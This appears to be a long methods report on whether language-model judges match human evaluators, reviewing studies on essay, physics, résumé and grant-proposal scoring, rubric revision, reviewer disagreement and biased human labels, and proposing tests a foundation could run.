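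Some evidence suggests that a model can need different instructions from people to reach the same standard. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave models edited rubrics and compared their scores with those of people who had used the originals, so any gain in agreement brought the model closer to the original standard. Adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with people from 0.45 to 0.55 for word choice in one set of student essays. The same edits lowered Llama 3.1's correlation from 0.55 to 0.51 and made little difference to GPT-4o's scoring of AI-written answers. These edits mostly added material to the rubric, whereas Purdue also changed what earns each score.

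More specific rubrics may help people too. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four instructors scored ten handwritten physics answers using broad skill levels, then ten others using a checklist, without seeing the model's scores. Their agreement rose from 0.88 to 0.94. But the answers were different and the checklist redefined the skills, so the rubric's format may not explain the increase. People also tend to agree more on easier questions, even when those questions don't measure the right thing.

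Purdue may instead have replaced its standard with one that the model could score. The initiative criterion fits this reading better, because the two students change places. People in the EvalGen study changed their criteria after seeing the work, whereas Purdue's team changed theirs after seeing how the model scored it, so they learned what the model could handle as well as what they wanted from applicants.

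*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how a clearer rubric can fail to bring judges closer to people. Han and Kim found the clauses on which five model judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. For AI-written news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Opus 5.5 never saw human labels, so it could settle what a clause meant without knowing how the experts had interpreted it. Purdue's coordinator could have corrected a wrong interpretation only after noticing it.

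The Purdue team may also have changed its mind about what to reward. Applicants must now describe a prolonged personal challenge "due to societal issues" and show perseverance to get full marks for reflection on challenges. The earlier rubric accepted any exceptionally difficult situation that had taught the applicant something. The new version isn't obviously easier for a model to score, so the team may have decided that this kind of hardship matters more.

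### Telling the two readings apart

Having people score the same statements under both rubrics would show whether the standard changed. Purdue could take 100 statements from across the range and have three trained readers score them with the earlier rubric and three others with the new one. None of the readers should see the model's scores.

If the new rubric only made the old standard checkable, readers who use it should agree with each other more but rank the applicants much as the other group does. If it replaced the standard, they may agree just as much but rank the applicants differently.

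The two sets of scores won't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing, because both contain noise. The highest correlation to expect is:

√(reliability of the old scores × reliability of the new scores)

If the three readers' average has a reliability of 0.6 under the earlier rubric and 0.9 under the new one, the ceiling on the correlation between the two sets of scores is √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then mean the rubrics measure nearly the same thing, though it might look like a large change to someone who hadn't calculated the ceiling. A correlation of 0.45 would mean the new rubric measures something substantially different.

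The model should then score the same statements with each rubric. If the new rubric brings its scores closer to the old human scores, the revision helped it apply the original standard. If its scores under the new rubric match only the new human scores, the model has learned a different standard. Purdue may already have half the data, because graders in earlier years scored statements without a model. It could run the judge on any of those statements it has kept.

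A low correlation wouldn't show that the new standard is worse. To find out which standard the programme prefers, the coordinator could read the statements that the two rubrics rank most differently, with the scores hidden, and say which applicants to admit.

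## How closely models match evaluators who disagree with each other

Suppose the foundation has three reviewers who often disagree about the same files. On criteria that a reviewer can check, there is fairly good evidence that a model can agree with such reviewers about as well as they agree with each other. The evidence is much more mixed for overall merit, where a sceptic would expect a model to miss what reviewers value in a good proposal. None of the studies below had a model review past human decisions. The closest one used grant proposals, and the rest used student work, AI-written answers or things people made with a chatbot.

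### Criteria that an evaluator can check

Models do well when the criteria are narrow. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 523 prompt configurations on 631 written answers by German students of economics and medicine. Two to five people had rated the answers on 103 separate criteria. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human rater, agreement within the group stayed level or rose on 91 of the 103 criteria. An organisation that picked one model and one prompt in advance would probably do somewhat worse, because the best result from several hundred attempts is partly luck.

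In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on physics questions, plots and essays. The questions came from school exams and textbooks, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three people marked each one. The models' marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.72 to 0.85 without the official solutions and 0.82 to 0.89 with them. With the solutions, the models were off by an average of 6.5% to 11% of the available marks, compared with 5.1% for the people. The human figure slightly understates their error, because each person's mark helped form the majority verdict used as the reference.

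Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false solutions, for example with the main number doubled or its sign reversed. The models' average error rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks. On five questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. Much of the models' agreement with people therefore depended on the solution being correct, and a model judge is likely to apply any mistake in an organisation's rubric.

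The models also agreed closely with people on 1,400 scientific plots, some made by students and some by AI. People and models scored each plot from 0 to 5 for things like sensible axes, labels and units, and the rank correlations between their scores were 0.84 to 0.91. For a set of 14 plots, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the human total by an average of 4.2 marks out of 70, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks.

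### School and university essays

Essay marking depends more on general impressions. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared six GPT and Llama models with human raters of school essays, using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The two human raters reached 0.72 with each other, and no model got above 0.30 with either of them.

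None of these was a frontier model. Part of the gap came from how they used the scoring scale. On one set of essays, Llama 3 had a weighted kappa of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57, so it ranked the essays better than it matched their human scores. The models tended to give short, underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did, and to mark down well-developed essays for small spelling and grammar mistakes.

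Newer models may have closed the gap. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) report a weighted kappa of 0.748 for Claude Fable 5.1 on a different set of school essays, compared with 0.745 between human raters. They ran that model on only 50 essays, though, and the 95% interval for its kappa is 0.59 to 0.85. The best of 18 open-weight models reached 0.604 on 1,000 essays.

The open-weight models bunched their scores in the middle and gave less credit for length than the human raters did. Word count had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores and 0.42 with the typical model's scores. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into scores, and this rule alone reached 0.688 on the remaining essays, better than any of the open-weight models. Combining the word count with the scores of the three best models raised it to 0.758. The human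 raters may have rewarded length itself, or the fuller arguments that longer essays tend to contain. Either way, the models didn't apply the raters' standard even though they had the right rubric.

Standards also differ between institutions. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 real psychology assignments from three British universities. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and made Gemini worse. All three used a much narrower range of marks than the humans, so a 10-point difference between two human marks became about 3 points or less.

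Earlier research on psychology degrees found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory courses. The Cambridge result falls within that range and the other two are just below it. But each assignment in the study had only one agreed human mark, so the study can't show whether the models understood Manchester Metropolitan's standard less well or its markers were less consistent.

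In Yeadon and colleagues' essay test, five experienced people each marked 55 scripts, and each script contained five short physics essays by a student or an AI. The markers hardly agreed at all, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 between any two of them. When the models had no guidance, their correlations with the five markers' average ranged from −0.01 to 0.15. Based on how much the five agreed, a sixth human marker would be expected to reach about 0.11. Most of the models were therefore about as good as another human marker, but neither a model nor a single human marker would be any use for ranking students.

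Adding scored examples to the prompt cut the average error of the models' combined marks, measured against the human average, from 13.4 marks to 3.2. That is less than half the 6.8 marks by which two people typically differed. But the rank correlation was still only 0.03, so the models' marks were roughly at the human level but barely reflected how people ranked the scripts. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a rule that gave every script 66 without reading it would have been off by only about 2.3 marks on average.

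### Messages, jokes and business advice

Some work has no correct answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to do three tasks with a chatbot: recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubric.

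| | Raters with each other | GPT-5 with the raters' average | Expected for a fourth rater with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture** | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| **Message** | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| **Acronyms** | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues average the first two columns across tasks, getting 0.298 and 0.301, and conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the second column compares the judge with the raters' average, which is easier to agree with than a single person, as in Rubin and Grissom's results. In the last column, which corrects for this, GPT-5 did better than a fourth rater would on the picture task, which had a target to compare with, and worse on the two open-ended tasks. With 54 submissions per task, the margins of error are too wide to be sure of any of these differences.

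*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared single raters with single raters, which is fairer. Forty-seven business experts wrote 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, such as how to handle a staffing problem under local rules. Six AI models wrote answers, which the experts and an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, assessed. Experts also answered 33 of the questions themselves, but the comparison with the judge covers only the AI answers.

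Kendall's tau measures agreement as the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge's tau with individual experts was 0.47 to 0.51, depending on whether they ranked the answers directly, scored them with a rubric or used a checklist. The tau between two experts was only 0.34 to 0.43.

Arnal and colleagues don't count this as a success for the judge. Its average rubric scores ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14, and they argue that exaggerating the differences between models in this way inflated the correlation. But stretching the scores can't raise tau, which depends only on their order.

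A better reason for caution is that the same six models answered every question, and the experts usually preferred the same ones. A rule that ignored the answers and always ranked the models in their overall order would have a tau of roughly 0.40 with an individual expert's ranking, based on the published average ranks. That is higher than the 0.34 between two experts and not far below the judge's 0.47.

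### Swedish grant proposals from 1994

The study closest to the foundation's work is *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* by Sandström and Thelwall (2026). They used 142 postdoctoral fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. Grant applications are usually confidential, but Swedish law makes these and the reviewers' scores public. Expert panels had scored each proposal from 0 to 4 on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence. An earlier study found bias against women in these scores.

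Sandström and Thelwall tested six medium-sized open-weight models, because a funder could run these on its own computers without sending out confidential proposals. They had each model score every proposal five times and averaged the scores. The mean rank correlation between a model and the experts' average score was 0.22. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 0.33, though most differences between models were within the margin of error. The mean correlation between one model and another was 0.34.

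The abstract describes Gemma's correlation of 0.33 as about half (56%) of the correlation between reviewers. But the human figure is the correlation between two panels, which was 0.62 on the 26 proposals that two panels had scored, and 0.33 is 53% of 0.62. The 56% probably comes from the paper's conclusion, which gives that figure for the average of all the models. With only 26 proposals, the correlation between panels could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

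Panels are also a harder standard than individual reviewers, because averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise. Suppose individual reviewers correlate with each other at 0.3, within the 0.2 to 0.4 range that Sandström and Thelwall cite from other funders, and each panel has four members. Two panels would then correlate at 0.63, close to the observed 0.62, and one extra reviewer would correlate with a panel's average at about 0.44. On those assumptions, the best model, at 0.33, did worse than an extra reviewer would have, but the gap was much smaller than the one between the model and a second panel.

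More worryingly, the models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the whole proposal, even though a reviewer needs to read about the methods to score them. Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses". Discussing journal articles, they suggest that models may pick up on topics and methods that experts tend to value.

Several features of the study probably hurt the models' performance. Sandström and Thelwall didn't know what instructions the reviewers had received, so they built the prompt from the descriptions of the score levels. They left out the figures and removed applicants' personal information, although competence was one of the three criteria. The human reviewers could draw on what they knew about the applicants and probably took the host laboratory into account. The models also had to judge what was original in 1994, and none of them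 was a frontier model. But their training data may have revealed who won funding, because researchers may acknowledge it on their CVs and in publications. Sandström and Thelwall think the models are unlikely to have used this information.

They suggest using such scores to sort applications or break ties. If a funder set aside the fifth of proposals that a model scored lowest, and the model's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.33, it would set aside about 9% of the fifth that experts rated highest, compared with 20% if the model's scores were random. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain already uses a model to sort proposals. To avoid rejecting strong ones, it has two experts review those with low scores and rejects a proposal at this stage only if both also think it is weak.

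### When disagreement limits a model and when it doesn't

Researchers often treat human disagreement as a limit on what a model can achieve. Morabito and colleagues call it the "practical ceiling" for an automated scorer, although their judge exceeded that ceiling on the picture task. Whether there is a limit, and where it lies, depends on why people disagree.

Suppose two of the foundation's reviewers correlate at only 0.3. They may both be trying to apply the same standard and doing it inconsistently, because they are tired or unsure. No model can predict random variation of this kind, so it limits agreement. If all their disagreement is noise, the highest correlation that any model can reach with one reviewer's scores is:

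√(correlation between reviewers) = √0.3 = 0.55

This limit is above 0.3 because the model's judgments can be free of noise even though the reviewer's aren't. The limit is higher still when the model is compared with the average of several reviewers. On the picture task, where raters correlated with each other at 0.387, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.81 with the average of three raters.

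But the two reviewers may also disagree because they want different things. One likes bold ideas and accepts a weak plan, while the other wants a plan that will work. Each would score the files almost the same way on a second reading. A model that follows the first reviewer's standard could agree very closely with that reviewer, even if the two reviewers agree little with each other.

To tell these situations apart, the foundation needs to know how well each reviewer's scores correlate with the same reviewer's scores on a second reading:

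| | Reviewers with each other | Reviewer with own second reading | Best model of what reviewers share | Best model of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only noise** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Mostly settled differences** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The last two columns give the highest possible correlation with one reviewer's scores. In the second row, a model that reached 0.55 would have learned everything the reviewers have in common but still wouldn't closely match either reviewer's scores.

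Averaging the scores doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the first reviewer gives a bold, risky proposal 9 out of 10 and a safe, dull one 3, and the second reviewer does the opposite. Both proposals average 6. A model that gives both a 6 matches the average exactly, but neither reviewer thinks the two are equally good. When reviewers apply different standards, the foundation has to choose one or write down how to trade boldness against feasibility.

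Sandström and Thelwall's review of earlier research suggests that grant reviewers often differ consistently because they weigh originality, feasibility and track record differently. They also write that low agreement between reviewers limits how well a model can do. This limit applies to a model that has to match whichever reviewer happened to read the proposal, but not to one that a funder sets up to follow a particular reviewer or an agreed set of priorities.

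None of these studies had evaluators score the same work twice, so they can't show how much of the disagreement was noise. For example, the five markers of the physics essays, whose agreement was 0.054, may have been marking almost at random, or each may have had a clear but different idea of a good essay. A model would have almost nothing to learn in the first case and five different standards to learn in the second.

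### What would settle it for one organisation

The foundation can answer the question for its own files with a fairly small experiment, which should use current models because older results may be badly out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 school essays with a weighted kappa of 0.748. MiniMax M2.7, an open-weight model released earlier in 2026, reached 0.610 on the same essays.

The prompt should state the criteria the reviewers use, including habits they have never written down, such as always forgiving a late budget or expecting a pilot study. The model and the reviewers should get the same material.

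The reviewers then have to score the same files separately, and rescore some of them a few weeks later, when they have mostly forgotten their first scores. Researchers often skip this step because it is expensive. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that AI picked the same top five students as the human examiners in one physics olympiad exam. But the exam had only one set of official marks, so nobody knows whether a second group of examiners would have matched those marks more closely than the AI did. *What a difference two years make* (2026), also about a handwritten physics exam, calls for independent human rescoring to find out how much disagreement comes from leniency or from different readings of incomplete answers.

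If the foundation's reviewers agree with their own earlier scores no more than with their colleagues' scores, their differences are mostly noise, and the foundation can average their scores and test the model against the average. If they agree much more with their own earlier scores, the foundation should compare the model with each reviewer separately. A model that correlates at 0.6 with one reviewer and 0.2 with another follows the first reviewer's standard, which the average correlation of 0.4 would hide.

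Once the foundation has chosen one reviewer's standard, it can give the same instructions to the model and to a colleague who hasn't scored the files, then compare both sets of scores with that reviewer's. If the model does clearly worse than the colleague, noise in the reviewer's scores can't be the reason, because the colleague had to match the same scores.

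## What agreement is worth when the human labels are biased

Sandström and Thelwall tested language models on the Swedish grant proposals against expert scores that an earlier study had found to be biased against women. If that study was right, a model that matched the experts more closely could have been a worse judge of the proposals. The models didn't see applicants' personal information, so any such bias would have lowered their agreement with the experts.

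### The Swedish fellowship scores

Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, obtained the reviewers' scores for 114 applicants, 62 men and 52 women. Five reviewers scored competence from 0 to 4, and the women averaged 2.21 and the men 2.46. The Medical Research Council awarded 16 fellowships to men and four to women.

The men might simply have had better publication records. To check this, Wennerås and Wold gave each applicant "impact points" for their papers, with more points for journals whose articles other researchers cite more often. They then ran a regression that also considered the applicant's field, education and committee, among other things. In their main model:

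competence = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 for men + 0.22 for ties to a committee member + 0.10 for a letter of recommendation

A woman therefore needed 0.21 / 0.0033, or about 64, more impact points than a man to get the same score, with a 95% interval of 35 to 93. That is roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 points, so Wennerås and Wold calculated that a woman had to be (40 + 64) / 40 = 2.6 times as productive as the average man. (The 40 is actually the average for all applicants, women included.)

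The ratio is so high partly because the reviewers gave little credit for publications. Another 40 impact points, equal to an average applicant's whole record, added only 0.13 to the score. The bonus for men was about a twentieth of the scale, but that could easily matter when 114 people compete for 20 places.

Decades later, Ulf Sandström went back to the archived records. In *Reproducibility* (2024), he reports several errors in the data and finds that, after adjusting for differences between fields, the scores disadvantaged men. In a later article, *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, he makes the milder claim that the original calculations can be reproduced, but that the gender effect largely disappears once the model allows for differences between committees and fields.

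Wennerås and Wold included field and committee in their regression, which corrects for a committee that scores everyone low, but not for fields in which researchers publish more. Sandström points out that laboratory-based fields published often in international journals in the 1990s, while some clinical fields had different publishing habits. Of the women, 62% had science degrees, compared with 38% of the men, most of whom had medical degrees. If more of the women worked in laboratory fields, a committee that knew those fields would rate their records lower than their impact points suggest, and some of the apparent bias would come from using impact points as the measure.

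RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, warns that controlling for past publications can mask earlier inequalities. If discrimination had held back some women's careers, a comparison of men and women with equal publication records would not show it. So even with complete records, researchers disagree about how biased these scores were.

Biased labels are hard to correct when studies disagree about the bias. In *Post Hoc Intervention as a Remedy for Gender Bias*, Bergman and Jönsson (2025) consider correcting grant scores after the review. An organisation could correct its labels in the same way before testing a judge on them, but it would need to know the size of the bias. Adding 0.21 to every woman's competence score would remove the bias if Wennerås and Wold were right, but would create a new one if Sandström's 2024 analysis was correct.

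### What biased labels do to the figures

Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply to the foundation, and 30 in each group deserve to pass. The reviewers pass the right 30 men but only 20 of the women, so they wrongly mark down ten. Three judges then assess the same applications:

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Detection rate | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies the reviewers exactly** | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 90% |
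| **Copies them, but also passes five weak applicants** | 95% | 0.90 | 90% | 85% |
| **Makes no mistakes** | 90% | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |

The detection rate here is the share of the reviewers' 50 rejections that the judge also rejects. All three measures of agreement rank the best judge last. If the foundation kept revising its prompt to raise agreement, it would eventually make a good judge biased, because no judge can exceed 90% agreement without rejecting at least one of those ten women.

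Breaking the results down by sex makes the best judge look even worse. It agrees with the reviewers about all the men but only 80% of the women, so it seems unreliable for women. Kim's correction would lower this judge's estimate of the share who deserve to pass from the correct 60% to 50%.

### Models that share the experts' habits

A model can share an evaluator's habits without seeing any of the evaluator's labels. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 35 Polish experts (18 physicians and 17 psychologists). The models got only the task instructions, with no scored examples. Experts and models all made decisions about fictional people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, so no model judged an expert's decision.

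Each expert read ten cases, and each model read 20 cases three times. Both rated how well each person functioned, from 1 to 5, and then judged whether the person needed constant or long-term care because of a significantly limited ability to live independently. Polish disability boards have to answer the same question, and a "yes" can entitle a family to substantial support.

Neither group's ratings of functioning were significantly related to how often its members approved support. Wodziński and colleagues call this inconsistent, because people who function less well should presumably get more support. But they appear to have compared raters, not individual cases, and they give no coefficient. Suppose two assessors each approve the four people they rated lowest, but one rates everybody a point higher. Both are consistent, but their average ratings differ even though they approve the same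 number of people. In a small sample, the lack of a significant relationship is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency.

Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but psychologists approved support in an average of 5.35 cases out of ten and physicians in only 3.67, a fairly large difference (d = 0.79). The models approved 3.57, about the same as the physicians and significantly fewer than the psychologists (r = 0.34). The models differed only slightly from the experts as a whole (r = 0.23).

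The published statistics for the models are only possible if the analysis counted 42 sets of ten answers, six sets from each model. Repeated runs of the same model aren't independent, so the comparisons with the models are less certain than their p-values suggest.

Polish rules define the ability to live independently in terms of "basic life needs". Most physicians took this phrase to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs. Most of the models' definitions resembled the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed communication as a need, but this didn't lead it to approve support more often.

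An organisation that tested one of these models against physicians' labels might find its approval rate about right, although similar rates don't prove that the model and the physicians approved the same people. The same model would look too strict against psychologists' labels. Neither test would settle what the law means by "basic life needs".

A standard audit for bias might have missed this. Wodziński and colleagues also changed the order of the information in some cases and the facial expression in an attached photograph in others. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models, though the changes may have been too subtle. The models also scored 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, compared with 29 for the experts, but these scores were unrelated to their decisions.

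### Comparing the gap between groups

Rubin and Grissom checked whether their models treated groups differently when scoring aspiring principals' answers about hiring teachers. For each item in the rubric, they ran a regression of this form:

score = a + b × model + c × group + d × (model × group)

Here "model" is 1 for a model's score and 0 for the human average, and "group" is 1 for one group, such as women, and 0 for the other. The coefficient b is how much more lenient the model is, and c is the gap between the groups in the human scores. The interaction coefficient, d, is the difference between the model's gap and the human gap.

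Suppose the human scorers give men an average of 3.2 and women 2.7, and the model gives them 3.5 and 3.0. Then b is 0.3, c is −0.5 and d is zero. The check finds no problem with the model, although the model's scores have the same half-point gap as the human ones. That gap could exist because the women's answers were weaker or because the scorers and the model share a bias, and a d of zero is compatible with both.

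With the foundation's 100 applicants, the check would raise no concern about the judge that copies the reviewers. The judge that makes no mistakes would have a positive d, because it closes the reviewers' 20-point gap between the pass rates of men and women. Someone who treated any difference from the human scores as a warning would reject the only unbiased judge. Rubin and Grissom acknowledge that models may replicate human biases at the same rate.

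They report that the interactions were generally small and not statistically significant. But of the 38 interactions they estimated across all six models together, four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. One concerned whether a written answer gave priority to academic achievement. The odds of non-White respondents getting credit for this, relative to White respondents, were 2.7 times as high in the models' scores as in the human scores (log-odds coefficient 0.99). In the interviews, women's odds on the same item, relative to men's, were 2.5 times as high in the models' scores. With so many tests, these results may be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that the models and humans treated groups alike.

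The non-significant results are also weak evidence because the samples were small. About 87% of the participants were White, so the 141 written answers in the test probably included fewer than 20 from non-White respondents. In ratings of how convincing the reasoning was, the interaction with race was 0.02 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from about −0.43 to 0.47. If the true difference had been 0.21, the size of the bonus for men in the Swedish scores, a test this imprecise would have found it significant only about 15% of the time.

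A better approach would be to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole interval falls below it. Rubin and Grissom would have needed roughly five times as many answers to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 in reasoning scores.

### Cases with a known answer

An organisation that doesn't trust its labels can test a judge on cases it has built to have a known right answer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using AI-written résumés for 186 advertised jobs. They started with a résumé that met every requirement for a job, then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a worse version, or added qualifications the employer preferred to make a better one. Nine models then had to pick the better of two résumés or decline to choose.

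| Picked the better résumé | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 87–93% | 99% |
| **GPT-5** | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82–88% | 98% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges reflect which of two AI models wrote the résumés. Most models erred mainly by refusing to choose, which is safer than picking the worse candidate if a person then looks at the pair. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

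Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of equally qualified candidates whose names, awards or memberships indicated their race and sex. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often overall, though not in every job, and GPT-5 showed hardly any difference. This is the opposite of what Wennerås and Wold found in Swedish reviewers. A model that disagrees with biased human labels may therefore have a different bias rather than be fairer.

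These tests cover only cases where one candidate has everything the other has and more, or where the two are equal. The foundation's difficult decisions involve trade-offs, such as a strong team with a doubtful recruitment plan, and nobody can construct the right answer to those without first choosing a standard. AI-written résumés also seem to be easier to judge than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from Reddit, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. They describe good results on their test as necessary but not sufficient.

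The foundation could still learn a lot from cases it constructs by altering real ones. It could take 50 old files and delete the officer's answer to a referee's serious objection, which should make the judge's verdicts harsher. It could also change only the applicant's name, which shouldn't affect the verdicts.

The same test works on people, so it can help show whether the labels are biased. The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review* describes an experiment in which experts reviewed 48 real grant proposals with the applicants' names changed. Their rankings showed no meaningful difference by race or gender. But all 48 proposals had won funding, so they may have been too strong for a small bias to matter. The researchers also say bias may enter at other points in the process.

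### Rebuilding a text from its label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a test that needs neither human labels nor built cases. If a label captures something important about a text, a model should be able to use it to write a similar text:

1. The model labels the original text, for example as "negative".
2. It writes many new texts from that label and a general description of the original's content, style and length.
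3. A program measures how similar in meaning the new texts are to the original.
4. The label fails if this similarity is lower than would be normal between texts that the model itself wrote from that label.

The result counts only if the model passes two other checks. First, it must assign its own texts the same labels it wrote them from, which Hansen calls annotation backtranslation. Second, texts written from different labels must be clearly different, which is called the separation property. A model that writes a cheerful text whatever the label would fail the second check.

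Hansen tried the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five passages about finance, including part of a bank's annual filing and a Reddit comment. All five passed when the labels were positive, neutral and negative. Three failed when the labels were "clear" and "vague", even though the prompts defined both words. The test caught a mistake when the model labeled the bank filing as discussing investments, but it also rejected some labels that seemed sensible.

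The test can't detect errors that cancel out, such as when a model reads positive texts as negative and also writes positive texts when asked for negative ones. Hansen considers this very unlikely, and for a simple word like "negative" it probably is. It seems more likely for a word like "sound", because the model can misunderstand the word in the same way in both tasks. If it takes long notes as a sign of a sound decision, it will label files with long notes "sound" and write long notes when asked to invent a sound decision. The invented files will then resemble the original, so the wrong label will pass the test.

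Grant files could also fail the separation check. Two files that differ only in whether the officer answered a referee would have nearly the same content, so the program might not distinguish them, in which case the foundation would learn nothing about its judge.

### Outcomes and second opinions

Comparing judges by what happened after a decision, instead of by anyone's opinion, can still fail to show which judge is better. Suppose the foundation funds only the 50 applicants its reviewers passed. The judge that copies the reviewers and the judge that makes no mistakes both pass all 50, so the results of those projects can't separate them. The two judges differ only on the ten women whom the reviewers wrongly rejected, and those women have no funded projects to follow up.

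The foundation could look at what rejected applicants did next, but a grant can itself change a career. A rejected applicant who published little in the next five years may have been a weaker researcher, or may just have lacked the money. Stavropoulou and Viney try to estimate the effect of funding on applicants to the UK's Medical Research Council in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*. If the foundation funded some borderline applications by lottery, comparing winners with losers would measure the effect of a grant, and the winners' results would show how applicants it might otherwise have rejected perform. The foundation would still learn little about applicants far from the borderline.

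The foundation could get an answer sooner by seeking a second opinion on the cases where the reviewer and the judge disagree. It could give a qualified adjudicator each file without the applicant's name, along with both verdicts and the reasons for them, and not say which are the reviewer's and which are the judge's. With the judge that makes no mistakes, the adjudicator would see all ten women's files and might find no good reason for rejecting them. With the judge that copies the reviewers, there would be no disagreements to send, so the foundation also needs to include some cases on which the two agree. A random 20 of the 50 shared rejections would contain about four of the women.

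The adjudicator may have the same bias as the reviewers, especially if they trained together. A well-written explanation can also be persuasive without being true. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes justified choosing one of two equal candidates by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Adjudicators should therefore write down their own verdict and reasons before reading anyone else's.

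### When copying the standard is the aim

The foundation may reply that it never asked for a judge better than its reviewers. Its board chose a lawful standard, its reviewers are accountable for how they apply it, and this year's applicants deserve the same treatment as last year's. If the reviewers are a little too harsh on risky projects, it is up to the board, not a model, to change that. This position is reasonable, particularly since models have their own biases. Similarly, whoever builds a judge for a Polish disability board has no authority to decide what "basic life needs" means.

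But an organisation's labels may not follow its standard. The Swedish council didn't let reviewers score applicants they had ties to. According to Wennerås and Wold's model, the other reviewers on the committee still gave those applicants 0.22 points more for competence than their records justified, which was worth about 67 impact points. A judge that matched these scores would have reproduced an advantage that the council's rule was meant to prevent. A high kappa between judge and reviewer doesn't measure whether the labels follow the standard, so an organisation that wants to copy its standard still has to compare the labels with it.

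Agreement also can't show whether the standard is lawful in practice. Reviewers may consistently mark down one group even when their rubric never mentions sex or race.

An organisation may also abandon its old standard once it sees how that standard worked. The year after Wennerås and Wold's paper, the Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions* reported that the Swedish council had drastically revised its criteria. A judge built to match the 1994 scores would have kept applying the old standard.

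## How writing an organisation's criteria into a judge can add hidden bias

Even if the foundation's labels are free of the biases that may have affected the Swedish scores, the foundation still has to put the reviewer's standard into words for the model. People disagree about whether a rubric conveys a standard, as written instructions would to a new colleague, or changes it. A change is easy to miss because a test against human labels can give the same result before and after it.

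### An edit that leaves the total unchanged

The foundation's rubric requires the officer to have dealt with every serious objection. Suppose the judge applies this criterion erratically, so the foundation changes it to "the notes answer every serious objection" and retests the judge on 200 labelled decisions. Of these, 180 came from Office A, where officers write everything down, and 20 came from Office B, where officers usually settle objections by phone.

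| Judge agrees with the reviewer | Office A | Office B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the edit** | 144 of 180 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| **After the edit** | 150 of 180 (83%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

After the edit, the judge agrees with the reviewer in office B no more often than chance. If office B makes 500 of the foundation's 5,000 decisions, the number on which the judge and reviewer disagree there would rise from about 100 to about 250. Anyone who looked only at the total would still approve the edit.

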